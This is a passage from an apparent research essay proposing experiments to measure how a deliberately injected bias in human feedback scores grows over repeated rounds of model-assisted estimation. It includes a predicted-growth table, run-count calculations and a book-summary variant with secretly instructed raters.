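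In one group, software would add 0.02 to the score of every week in which the ventilation overhaul was still unpaid. In a control group, it would leave the scores alone. People's ordinary mistakes and the models' copying errors would affect both groups, so the average difference between them would show what became of the injected bias. For a plan that never pays for the overhaul, the three patterns predict these differences:

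| Rounds | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 3.73 |

Ten rounds would be much more informative than five. After five rounds, the difference between groups needs to be measured with a standard error of roughly 0.01. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, that takes about 50 runs per group. After ten rounds, a standard error of 0.03 is enough, which takes six runs per group as long as the variation does not grow with the horizon.

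The experiment should also record decisions, since a bias that changes no choice does no harm. Suppose delaying the overhaul causes a one-time loss of 0.1 and has no other effect. The wrong plan would then win from round 4 onward if L is 1.2, and from round 6 onward if L is 1. If L is 0.8, it would never win, because the bias approaches 0.1 without exceeding it.

People have to take part in every round. If software simply added their weekly scores to the old estimates, an error that grew by 0.02 a round would only confirm the arithmetic. We don't yet know how people respond to an estimate that is already too high. They might notice and correct it, which would lower L, or become more confident in it, as the people who researched GPT-4's answers did. Some groups should therefore give their own judgment before they see the model's estimate.

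Additional groups could test the other predictions. Random errors of the same average size should do less damage if the clinic chooses among few options. A bias that follows changes in the condition of the equipment should mostly cancel. Results for situations that never occurred in the weeks people scored should be kept separate, so that errors from unfamiliar cases aren't confused with the injected bias.

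A second version of the experiment could use the book summaries, which already involve human raters and four levels. Experimenters could instruct one group of raters at the lowest level to prefer summaries that flatter the main character, without telling raters at higher levels. People who had read the relevant part of the book would then judge how excessive the flattery was at every level. This would be expensive, since Wu and colleagues estimate that judging or writing a whole-book summary without help from lower-level summaries costs over 50 times as much per example.

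An injected bias has a known size, but people may notice it more easily than a mistake they make naturally. The experiment would therefore also need a natural bias, such as the generosity of Knox and Stone's trainers. Researchers could measure the size of that bias at the shortest horizon, before the first extension.
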